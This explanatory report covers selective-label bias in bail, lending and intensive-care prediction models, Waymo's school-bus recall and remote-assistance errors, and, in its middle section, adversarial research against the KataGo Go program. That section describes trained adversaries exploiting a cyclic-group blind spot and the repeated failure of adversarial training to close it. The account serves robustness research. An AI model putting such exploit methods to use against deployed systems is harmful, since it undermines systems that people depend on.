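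The judges did worse than the model that predicted their decisions. Detaining people in the order the predicted judge suggested would have achieved the second fifth's 9.9% reduction with 4.7 points more detentions instead of 6.6. This advantage might have come from averaging over many judges, which cancels out individual quirks, so Kleinberg and colleagues also built a separate model of each judge who had heard at least 5,000 cases. These models also outperformed the judges' actual decisions. When judges departed from their own habits, perhaps because of a mood or a defendant's appearance, their decisions got worse on average. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this kind of inconsistency pattern noise, and here it is measured by its effect on outcomes. Some judges may still have noticed useful things in some cases.

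The finding also affects how much the missing outcomes distort what the model learns. In the example of the 100 defendants, the judge's cue was informative, so the people she released differed from those she detained. If she had chosen the 50 by tossing a coin, about 40% of the released group would have failed to appear, and the model would have learned the right figure. Noisy decisions are unfair to the people they affect, but they produce better training data than decisions based on an informative cue that nobody records.

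### How an error can sustain itself

If a court did release all 100 defendants on the model's advice, it would soon see 40 failures, and retraining would correct the estimate. Retraining would not correct an overestimate that led the court to detain them all. Suppose a court detains everyone whose estimated risk is 50% or more, and people with a certain kind of file have a true risk of 20%. By bad luck, five of the first ten released fail to appear, which would happen about 3% of the time. The model now estimates the risk at 50%, so the court detains everyone with such a file. No further outcomes arrive, and the estimate can stay at 50% indefinitely. With thousands of kinds of file, this will happen to some of them.

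Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that a model retrained only on the cases it accepted can end up as far from the right model as its settings allow. Their proof uses a small example that can be read as a lender with two types of applicant, both of which always repay. Nine in ten applicants are of the first type. The model has one adjustable number, which can be zero or positive. At zero it accepts everybody, and learning from everybody would set the number to zero. At any positive value it accepts only the second type. Because those applicants all repay, retraining pushes the number up to its maximum. The lender sees a perfect repayment record and keeps refusing the 90% of applicants who are of the first type, although they would all have repaid.

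Nobody in this example changes their behaviour in response to the model. Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated a lender whose decisions do affect people, since a loan could raise or lower an applicant's credit score. In each of 400 rounds, the model assessed 100,000 applicants and was retrained. Retraining only on accepted applicants led to a different model from the one that full information would have produced. Adding data from earlier rounds hardly helped, because that data also left out rejected applicants.

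In intensive care, a prediction can bring about the outcome it predicts, which researchers in the field call a self-fulfilling prophecy. Many patients whose hearts have been restarted remain in a coma, and doctors and families must decide whether to continue life support. Suppose doctors believe that nobody with a certain sign wakes up, when five in 100 would if kept on life support. If they withdraw it from all 100, all 100 die, and the hospital's records match the belief. A model trained on those records will predict no recoveries, and a doctor who consults it will think it confirms what she already believed.

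*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the evidence disappears in this way. Of 2,497 comatose patients at one American hospital, 1,429 had no usable outcome. Doctors had withdrawn or limited treatment for 867, and the other 562 had suffered organ failure or another cardiac arrest before anyone could tell whether their brains would recover.

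Both simple ways of handling these patients distort the model's predictions. If a developer counts them all as failures to recover, the model mostly learns to predict when doctors give up. If the developer leaves them out, the model learns from the remaining 1,068 patients, of whom 68% recovered, and overestimates the chances of the sicker people for whom the prediction matters most. Shen and colleagues trained a neural network the second way. Its estimates for the patients without outcomes differed from specialists' estimates by 41 percentage points on average, and most were higher.

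### When a test decides who counts as ill

Denying bail or withdrawing life support prevents the outcome that would have shown whether the decision was right. In diagnosis, the disease is present whether or not anyone tests for it, but it enters the model's data only if a doctor orders the test. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) describes how this can reverse a model's ranking of patients.

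They studied how to predict acute coronary syndrome from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Acute coronary syndrome is a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, and it includes heart attacks. To confirm the diagnosis, doctors have to thread a tube into the patient's arteries. Some forms of the disease change the ECG, but others may leave it normal. A doctor who sees a normal ECG will order the procedure only if something else worries her, such as the patient's pain or a blood test. The following invented figures show what happens when a model is given only the ECG.

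| ECG | People | Ill | Tested | Ill among the tested | Ill among the untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 1,000 | 400 | 900 | 360 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Normal | 1,000 | 100 | 95 | 50 (53%) | 50 of 905 (5.5%) |

Among tested patients, those with a normal ECG are ill more often than those with an abnormal one, because doctors chose to test them for other reasons. A model trained on tested patients would learn that a normal ECG indicates higher risk, which is badly wrong for everyone who wasn't tested.

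Schubert and colleagues found this reversal in real patients. They trained three ECG models to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery after the procedure, using data from patients who had undergone it at an urban teaching hospital. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the outcome higher than one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The models' AUROCs were between 0.740 and 0.770 among patients who had the procedure. Among untested patients, for whom the outcome was death or another serious cardiac event within 30 days, they were between 0.381 and 0.478, so the models would have been worse than random selection at finding overlooked patients.

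The two scores measure slightly different things, since a patient can die within a month for reasons other than a missed heart attack. A further experiment by Schubert and colleagues makes the explanation more convincing. They trained separate models on different forms of the disease, using data from a hospital in Chongqing, and applied them to the same untested Americans. Models trained on three categories of heart attack scored between 0.680 and 0.709. A model trained on unstable angina, which often leaves the ECG normal, scored 0.310. Among the untested patients, 34.3% of those this model ranked in the lowest-risk tenth had a serious event, compared with 5.7% of those in the highest-risk tenth.

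Developers should train an ECG model on diseases that an ECG can detect, even if doctors care about a broader diagnosis, and test it on people whom nobody chose to examine. A developer who measured accuracy only on tested patients would have preferred the wrong model, because the one trained on the broad diagnosis scored better in that group.

### What the remedies can do, and what they cost

Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people it underrepresents. That works only if the records contain whatever determined who got into the sample. In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, weights based on the ECG alone did not prevent the reversal, but weights that also used the doctors' other information did. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue that standard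 corrections often fail even when the records are complete. For example, if every judge detains a certain kind of defendant, the sample of released defendants includes nobody of that kind to give more weight to.

The most direct remedy is random exploration, which means accepting a few randomly chosen cases that the system would refuse and seeing what happens. In the bail example, a court that wanted to learn the 60% failure rate of the detained group to within about 14 points would have to release about 50 such defendants at random, and about 30 would fail to appear. The harm falls partly on other people, such as a victim or witness who has to wait for a trial. But the 20 who would have appeared are spared jail, and without the experiment nobody would know that such defendants existed. A lender can treat the losses from a few random loans as the price of information, though a borrower who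 cannot repay is also worse off. An invasive heart test carries risks for a patient with no sign of disease. With life support, it is hard to see how a hospital could justify choosing at random whose treatment to continue against the judgement of doctors and family.

Existing differences between decision-makers provide some of the same information without a new experiment. *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024) used the near-random assignment of New York's bail judges to correct for the missing outcomes. It reports that the resulting algorithms removed discrimination between Black and white defendants and predicted misconduct more accurately.

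Where outcomes can never be known, experts can estimate them. In the data that Shen and colleagues used, three to five specialists estimated each of the 1,429 patients' chances of waking up and surviving if treatment had continued. Shen and colleagues trained further versions of their network to move closer to these estimates, while giving more weight to known bad outcomes. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a related method for cases on which experts consistently agree. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better.

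| Version | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from specialists, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate use of estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong use of estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

All three versions rank the patients with known outcomes equally well, but the two that used the specialists' estimates gained agreement with specialists at the expense of much less accurate probabilities. Giving every one of those patients the average recovery rate of 68% would produce a Brier score of about 0.22, which is better than either of those two versions achieved. Agreement with specialists also doesn't guarantee that the model is right. If specialists are too pessimistic about certain patients, their estimates will carry that pessimism into the model, and the predictions will continue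 to be self-fulfilling. The method places no direct burden on patients, but it takes a lot of specialists' time.

A third approach is to admit ignorance and report a range. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains the arithmetic with loans. If an AI system would refuse an applicant whom a loan officer accepted, the repayment record settles who was right. If the system would accept someone the officer refused, nothing does. Suppose that there are ten such people among 100 applicants, and that wrongly accepting and wrongly refusing count as equally bad. The system would make ten more errors than the officer on these cases if all of them defaulted, and ten fewer if all repaid. The range is therefore 20 points wide:

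width = (1 + *c*) × share of cases that people refuse and the AI system would accept

*c* is the loss from wrongly refusing someone divided by the loss from wrongly accepting someone. The range reflects the uncertainty but may be too wide to show which of the two is better.

A randomized trial can give a single estimate, rather than a range, for a slightly different question, whether people decide better with AI advice than without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues developed a method for such trials, which D'Amour discusses in a commentary. Suppose that one random group of 1,000 applicants goes to loan officers with AI advice and another goes to officers without it. Both sets of officers accept 700 people, of whom 50 default in the group with advice and 70 in the other. We don't know how many would have defaulted if everyone had received a loan, but randomization makes that number about the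 same in both groups. The officers with advice must therefore have refused about 20 more people who would have defaulted and about 20 fewer who would have repaid, for a total of about 40 fewer errors. This assumes that a loan turns out the same way whoever approved it, and that one applicant's loan does not affect another's. A person still makes every decision, which raises fewer ethical concerns, but the trial gives only a range for how well the AI system would do alone.

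Valdrighi and colleagues also use ranges during training. For each refused applicant, their method calculates the lowest and highest chance of repayment consistent with the records of similar people who were accepted, and trains the model against the less favourable end. By the end of the simulation, the average range for refused applicants had narrowed to between 16% and 24%, and the model was closer than the competing models to the one that full information would have produced. But the method depends on how sharply the chance of repayment can change between similar applicants, which cannot be determined from accepted cases alone. In one version, they estimated this from a small number of applicants accepted at random, so a little exploration was still necessary.

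Regulators face the same choice between a precise number and a defensible one. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn that accuracy measured only on observed outcomes may overstate performance where it matters most. Giving a single figure for the whole population requires assuming that people with missing outcomes are no different from others with the same recorded characteristics. The 100 defendants violate this assumption. Liu and colleagues show that, for certain measures of accuracy and fairness, the available data can sometimes identify a replacement algorithm that is more accurate for both of two groups, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been.

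### Do human experts have the same gaps?

Human experts also can't learn from some of their errors, because they never see what would have happened if they had decided differently. A judge never learns which of the defendants she detained would have come to court. When a doctor withdraws life support because she expects a patient to die, the death seems to confirm her prediction even if the patient could have survived. Kahneman and Klein's condition for trustworthy intuition is good feedback over many cases, which neither experts nor algorithms get for these decisions. Some hidden errors do surface later, as when a woman develops cancer soon after a clear mammogram, but the doctor who read the mammogram may not hear about it.

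A doctor who knows why a patient was tested is less likely to be misled by the reversal that Schubert and colleagues found. If she ordered the procedure because of severe chest pain, she has no reason to think a normal ECG was the warning sign. An ECG model cannot tell what prompted the procedure unless its developers also give it the symptoms and blood tests.

The gaps are easier to find with algorithms than with judges. A researcher can run an algorithm on a million old cases and list every one where it disagrees with the original decision, but a judge can't decide last year's cases again as if she had never seen them. Human judges, however, differ in leniency. When a strict judge detains a certain kind of defendant, a lenient colleague releases someone similar, and the outcome is recorded. If every court adopted one algorithm with one threshold, much of the noise that Kleinberg and colleagues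 measured would disappear, along with the differences in leniency that allowed them to measure it.

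## Why can a superhuman Go program lose in ways an amateur would not?

Unlike courts and hospitals, where some outcomes are missing, Go produces a winner in every game, and a program can play itself millions of times and learn from every result. Yet KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, has lost most of its games against an opponent that amateurs can beat. Its developer trained it on the kind of position in which it had lost, and researchers then beat it again in slightly different positions. They measured the results each time, so there is unusually good evidence of what the program learned from its defeats.

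### How KataGo learns

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones never move once placed. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are called its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty, and the whole group then comes off the board. Much of the skill in Go is judging early whether a group will survive, because losing a large one usually loses the game.

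KataGo's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, a search procedure uses the network to explore how the game might continue. It repeatedly tries a promising sequence of moves and gets the network's estimate for the resulting position, concentrating on moves that lead to good estimates. Each repetition is called a visit, so more visits mean a deeper search.

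KataGo trains by playing against itself. Its network is then adjusted so that its move probabilities come closer to the results of the search and its estimates of who will win come closer to who won. The improved network plays the next games. According to KataGo's website, volunteers' computers have contributed about 95 million games to the training run that began in 2020.

### The cyclic attack

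Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, called an adversary, to beat the strongest KataGo network of 2022. The adversary played frozen copies of KataGo rather than itself, starting with an early, weak version and moving to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves in those games. It could run KataGo's network to predict its replies, but had no access to the weights.

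The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked only when KataGo searched very little or not at all. The researchers added a rule against early passing, after which the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They then trained a new adversary against the protected version, and it found a much more serious weakness.

The new adversary gets KataGo to build a cyclic group, a group of stones connected in a closed ring, around a few of the adversary's stones. Meanwhile, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it, which would gain liberties. A human player would do this in time, but KataGo waits too long and loses the whole ring at once.

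At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best professionals, but it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the adversary. At ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move even on an expensive home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary plays badly and loses to amateurs.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of these games and often fell sharply only one move before the capture. Schneier and Sanders describe this kind of confident error in language models. Extra search is a weak safeguard against it because the search relies on the same network. If the network rates a doomed ring as safe, the search will keep returning good estimates until it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture.

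The attack is simple enough for a person to copy. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. People have also used the attack against other leading programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo.

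### Training on the lost positions

The obvious response is adversarial training, which here means training KataGo on the kinds of position that made it lose. In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began to start eight in every 10,000 self-play games from hand-written positions containing cyclic groups. KataGo played these games out and used the results to correct its estimates. As players online found other versions of the attack, Wu added more positions. By May 2023, KataGo won all 50 test games against the original adversary, even with only 32 visits.

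Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further, this time against the May 2023 network, and it began to win again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) did the same with two later networks. The table shows how often each adversary beat the network it was trained against.

| KataGo network | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Adversary's wins with deeper search |
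|---|---|---|
| 2022, before adversarial training | 97% | 72% at 10 million visits |
| May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

Each row involves a different adversary, so the increase after May 2023 doesn't mean that KataGo was becoming easier to beat. The adversary trained against the May 2024 network was more effective. It won 35% of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, more than the adversary trained to beat that network. All four adversaries used cyclic groups, though the rings and the stones inside them varied.

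Between the results in the last two rows, KataGo's developer trained it on positions from the December 2023 attack, and that adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then produced the adversary in the last row by retraining an older one for 293 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). They estimate that training the May 2024 network took about 41,500 GPU-days. Even counting the earlier training it built on, the adversary used 9% as much computing power as KataGo.

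Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to rings. In the "gift" attack, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones. KataGo could normally capture one stone in return, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it. The adversary's capture revives one of its dead groups. The mistake is odd because KataGo's network receives an input marking the moves this rule forbids, and trading two stones for one would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. The gift adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it did worse against deeper search. After KataGo had trained on such positions, the same adversary lost all 200 test games.

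### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer had included only a small share of adversarial games in its training, to protect its ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues trained it more heavily against adversaries. Starting from the 2022 network, they trained KataGo against the current adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. When KataGo was training in each round, it played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

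KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it could still beat the earlier ones. But the adversary from the ninth round still won 59% of games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. A newly trained adversary, which had never played the intermediate versions, also used a cyclic group. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

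The defence also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. The final network lost 66% of its games against the 2022 network it had started from, with 4,096 visits each. The rounds also required a lot of computing power, because finding the attacks took 18 times as much as training against them.

### Learning the examples without the concept

A person who has lost a ring, or seen it happen, can learn the general rule that a ring needs liberties like any other group, so the player must capture the stones inside before the ring runs out of liberties. The rule covers rings of every size, anywhere on the board. Tseng and colleagues judge that people would find the variants of the attack about equally easy to handle, and that an amateur could defend against them virtually every time. KataGo still lost to new variants after training on many examples.

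One can check whether a system has learned such a concept by testing it on a new case that a person would treat as the same problem. At 4,096 visits, the May 2024 network lost 3% of games to the adversary whose positions it had trained on, but 75% to the adversary with a different ring. A developer who tested it only against the old adversary would have thought the problem almost solved.

KataGo did more than memorize boards. It beat the old adversaries in games it had never seen, and the network trained over nine rounds could handle nine versions of the attack. What it learned applied to similar positions, but to a narrower range than a person's rule would cover.

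The failure signal may partly explain this. A lost game shows that the network's estimates for the positions in it were too high, and training changes the weights to lower them. Many changes would do that. The network could learn to count the ring's liberties correctly, or it could learn to lower the estimate whenever a certain shape appears inside a ring. If both methods predict the results of the training games equally well, the score gives no reason to prefer counting, which is the more general method. A human player can get an explanation along with the result, like the doctor whose colleague points out the shadow she missed.

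Tseng and colleagues propose a standard called human robustness that would exclude errors of this kind. An imaginary, all-knowing observer chooses when a person of ordinary skill takes over from the system. The system is human-robust if no choice of moments would let that person, without hindsight, consistently and intentionally get a substantially better outcome. "Consistently" excludes lucky guesses, and "intentionally" excludes accidental successes, such as when a beginner wastes moves capturing stones that were already lost and happens to block the attack. None of the defended programs meets the standard, even when the person is an amateur.

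The standard does not count the many positions in which KataGo would play better than the person. Applied to the 100 scans that a doctor and a program both read, it tests only whether the program ever errs where the doctor would reliably be right.

### What causes the weakness?

The first suspected cause was the type of network. KataGo and the other programs that lost to cyclic attacks probably all use convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. Information about a large ring of stones has to pass through many layers before the network can treat the ring as one group. KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a local method of judging whether a group is alive, which fails when the group is large.

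Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolution explains this weakness by building a Go program around a vision transformer, a network in which distant parts of the board can influence each other directly. By their estimate, the program reached the level of the top human players at 32,768 visits. A cyclic adversary retrained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had never trained against such a network, won 2.5% of games when it used 512 visits. Convolution therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although a much larger transformer might do better.

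A mixture of the two designs looks more promising. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues compared a purely convolutional network with one of similar depth that alternated convolutional and transformer layers. They started games from 24 positions that already contained rings and played each one 30 times against the original adversary. The attack succeeded in 70.4% of games against the convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one. But these were small networks, and nobody trained a new adversary against the mixed one. KataGo's own defences also looked good until new adversaries were trained against them.

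Tseng and colleagues ruled out convolution as the sole cause and consider self-play a likely one. When KataGo plays itself, both sides make the same misjudgement. If the network rates a ring as safe, the side that owns it will not defend it, and the other side is unlikely to attack it. The ring survives, so KataGo's estimate appears correct and no failure signal arises. KataGo's own decisions keep it away from the cases that would expose its mistake, as with the court that detains everyone with a certain kind of file.

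An earlier case fits this explanation. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes a difficult Go problem that all modern programs failed, despite hundreds of thousands of ordinary self-play games. KataGo's developer had to train it specifically on that problem for a week.

This explanation is still a conjecture. Ju and colleagues trained their networks on a million games between strong human players, not on self-play, and the convolutional one was still vulnerable. Self-play therefore cannot be the only source of the weakness. Human games presumably also contain few such rings of stones, so too little variety in training could explain both results. Researchers could test this directly by training a program against many different opponents and then letting a new adversary attack it. Tseng and colleagues suggest training of this kind as a possible remedy.

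Wang and colleagues also compared the network's internal activity on two boards that differed by a single stone, so that a ring was complete on one and broken on the other. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels (separate streams of numbers within the layer) differed sharply. The researchers then gave the completed ring to an adversarially trained version of KataGo. Its activity differed from the original network's in a similar pattern, again concentrated in those channels. This suggests where the misjudgement arises and which part of the network the training changed, but it does not show what the channels compute or why the change did not work for other rings.

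### How much do these defeats matter?

Adversarial training did make the attacks harder. The original adversary, trained against limited search, soon beat much deeper search too. After the nine rounds, the newly trained adversary stopped improving when it faced deep search. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute compared with finding it, so training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Their result with the May 2024 network is less encouraging, since an adversary needed only modest retraining to beat it.

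Ordinary opponents do not cause these losses. Amateurs and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, but he started each game with a two-stone advantage. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he had studied the program for months and won the deciding game by calmly securing territory. Before the match, he had said that beating AI without an advantage was currently impossible, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026). The cyclic weakness hardly matters to someone who uses KataGo to review normal games. A similar weakness would matter in a system that people have a reason to defeat, such as a fraud detector, because they would look for rare cases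 of this kind and share what they found.

People can also lose a game that looks won. Shin had an estimated chance of winning above 99% in his first game against KataGo when he made a mistake in one corner and lost. Nobody knows how many weaknesses a trained adversary would find in a professional. The researchers could play thousands of games against a frozen copy of KataGo, which made the same kind of mistake each time, whereas a professional would start to change her play after a few strange defeats. The experiments show that people can avoid this particular trap, but not whether programs are more exploitable than people in general.

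The networks in these results are also now more than two years old. KataGo's website lists a larger type of network from May 2024, which Tseng and colleagues did not test, and strong new networks from March and April 2026. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, a notice from a company that sells Go analysis, reports that KataGo has since released transformer-based networks that make fewer reading mistakes in complicated fights. There appears to be no published attack on any KataGo network newer than the one from May 2024, so it is unknown whether the newest networks still lose ring-shaped groups of stones.

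## What happens when a fleet of driverless cars is corrected after a failure?

Every game that KataGo lost had a recorded result, but a driverless car can break the law without causing a crash or a complaint, so its developer may not learn of the failure unless somebody notices it. In the autumn of 2025, people in two American cities noticed driverless taxis run by Waymo, an Alphabet company, passing school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo updated the software in every car within two months of the first known case. A year later, the federal regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked.

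### From a video in Atlanta to a recall

Drivers in the United States must stop and wait while a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign to let children on or off. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator inside approached such a bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus and down its whole left side, passing close to children who were getting off. A media report of this led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to open an investigation on 17 October. The opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists only that incident, but NHTSA thought there had very likely been earlier ones, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

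Austin's school district films passing vehicles from its buses, and its count of school bus safety violations by Waymo cars had risen to 19 by 24 November, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. Topka asked whether the company had done so, whether it had fixed the software and whether it would file a recall. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes one of the 19 cases, in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded six violations.

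Waymo had installed a fix by the time of Topka's email. It explained the fault on 10 December in a recall filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars had long had a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature then moved the car past the bus's flashing lights.

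The fault therefore came from two parts combining, each with a sensible purpose. The update changed their order of priority so that a car stays where it is for a school bus with its lights flashing or its arm out, even if the software calculates that the car is in the way. Waymo also improved the cars' behaviour around school buses in other ways. The filing does not specify whether engineers retrained a model or rewrote a rule.

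Waymo's monitoring had found the first known case on 22 September, the day of the Atlanta incident. A car slowed to 5 mph but continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm, and nobody issued a citation. Engineers noticed that such events were becoming more frequent and traced the cause in October. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to update the cars before the next regular release, and they received the update between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

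No car had to go to a garage for this recall, and the repair was complete more than three weeks before the filing. The filing put the cause, the affected software versions and the date of the repair on public record, so NHTSA could check whether the behaviour had stopped after that date.

### Did the update work?

The violations continued, and Austin's school district had counted 24 by the middle of January 2026, School Transportation News reported. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, to examine whether the repair was adequate. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulator's statement that "a majority of incidents occurred after the ... remedy date". NHTSA has not found that the repair failed. Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received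 no citations since March 2026.

Both statements can be true, because neither gives a rate. The first known case came eight weeks before the update was finished, and the query came almost a year after it. Suppose there were 20 incidents before the update was finished and 30 after. The rate before was then 2.5 a week. If the later 30 were spread over roughly 36 weeks of school, the rate fell to 0.8 a week, and the update removed about two-thirds of the problem. If all 30 happened in the 13 or so school weeks before March, the rate was still 2.3 a week, and the update had achieved very little by then.

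Only NHTSA and Waymo can do this calculation with the real numbers. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the query filing, the regulator marked the total as confidential and listed eight citations from Austin. Citations are also an incomplete record of failures, because someone has to see the violation or a camera has to film it, and an official then has to act. Waymo's first known case produced no citation, so incidents can occur in a period without citations. Schools were also closed for part of the time since March.

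NHTSA will also try to establish what caused the later incidents. Their causes may differ from the one Waymo described in its recall, and in one case there is good evidence that the cause was different.

### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, set out what followed in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account based partly on video:

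1. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.
2. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the company's cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. A fourth car passed the bus.
4. The assistant, who was in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out.
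5. The Waymo car drove past the bus, and the car behind it did the same.

Nobody was hurt. The November update was meant to stop a car from moving off when it seemed to be in the way, and this car did wait. It moved only after a person wrongly told it that the signals were off. Fixing the original fault perfectly would probably not have prevented this violation.

The assistant gave the wrong answer, but it led to a traffic violation only because the software treated one person's one-word answer as permission to go. Waymo had chosen the question, what the assistant could see, and how the car would respond to the answer. Waymo could address the assistant's error by training its assistants better or asking two of them, or it could change the software so that cars stay stopped for a bus until its arm folds in, regardless of the assistant's answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable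 cause.

A single penalty for the whole episode would train the driving software poorly, because the car's first decision, to stop, was right. Four human drivers had failed to stop. This is another case of the credit assignment problem, with one of the steps taken by a person.

NHTSA had asked about this risk nearly six weeks earlier. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter of 3 December, required Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed. For each incident, NHTSA also asked for video, the software version, the car's planned path and the movements it had predicted for others nearby. Investigators cannot get a record like that from a human driver, who can only report what she remembers, and her memory may be wrong or further altered by hindsight. With the car's record, engineers can look for the step that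 failed and run a new version of the software on the same scene.

### One update for every car, and one fault in every car

A traffic fine corrects at most one driver. A woman ticketed in Austin for passing a school bus may never do it again, but the ticket doesn't change how people drive in Atlanta. Waymo updated 3,067 cars in 12 days, including any that had never encountered a school bus. The correction stays in place on every car, whereas a human driver might forget it or ignore it when in a hurry.

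The fault had spread in the same way. Waymo estimated that all 3,067 cars had it, and said the behaviour did not occur before the August release. Thousands of human drivers who have always stopped for school buses will not all start judging other traffic differently in the same month and become liable to drive past the buses. At two million miles a week, the fleet covered about 16 million miles between the first known case and the end of the update. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need more than 1,300 years to cover that distance. Over that many miles, even a fault that appears only in rare circumstances will appear many times.

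The whole fleet shared another fault besides the school-bus one. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on higher-speed roads. Waymo had already given all the affected cars an interim remedy when it filed the recall in May 2026.

A company can also protect people by restricting its cars while engineers look for the cause of a failure. According to its recall filing with NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving in 2026 after problems at construction zones, began updating the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June. Austin's school district was still asking for a similar restriction around school hours in January. Such restrictions cost the company fares and leave passengers to travel some other way, perhaps with a human driver. But the one Austin's school district requested would have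 prevented the violation of 12 January, whose apparent cause the software update did not address.

An update can introduce a new fault, as the August release did with the school-bus fault while changing something more general. A repair may also cover only cases like those that prompted it, as KataGo's did. Waymo therefore validates an update before release and installs it in stages, so cars keep driving with the old fault until the update reaches them.

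### The San Francisco blackout

Cars that share software can also fail at the same time if something puts them all in the same situation. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across part of the city. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. In a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood still while they waited for a reply.

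A remote-assistance service can have enough staff when cars need help independently, yet be overwhelmed when a blackout affects many of them at once. In an invented example, 1,000 cars each need an assistant 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons. On average ten need help at once, and the number rarely exceeds 20, so 25 assistants are plenty. Then a blackout turns off the traffic signals, and 300 cars request help within a minute. If each request takes 30 seconds, 25 assistants need six minutes to answer them all, and the cars keep reaching more dark signals in the meantime.

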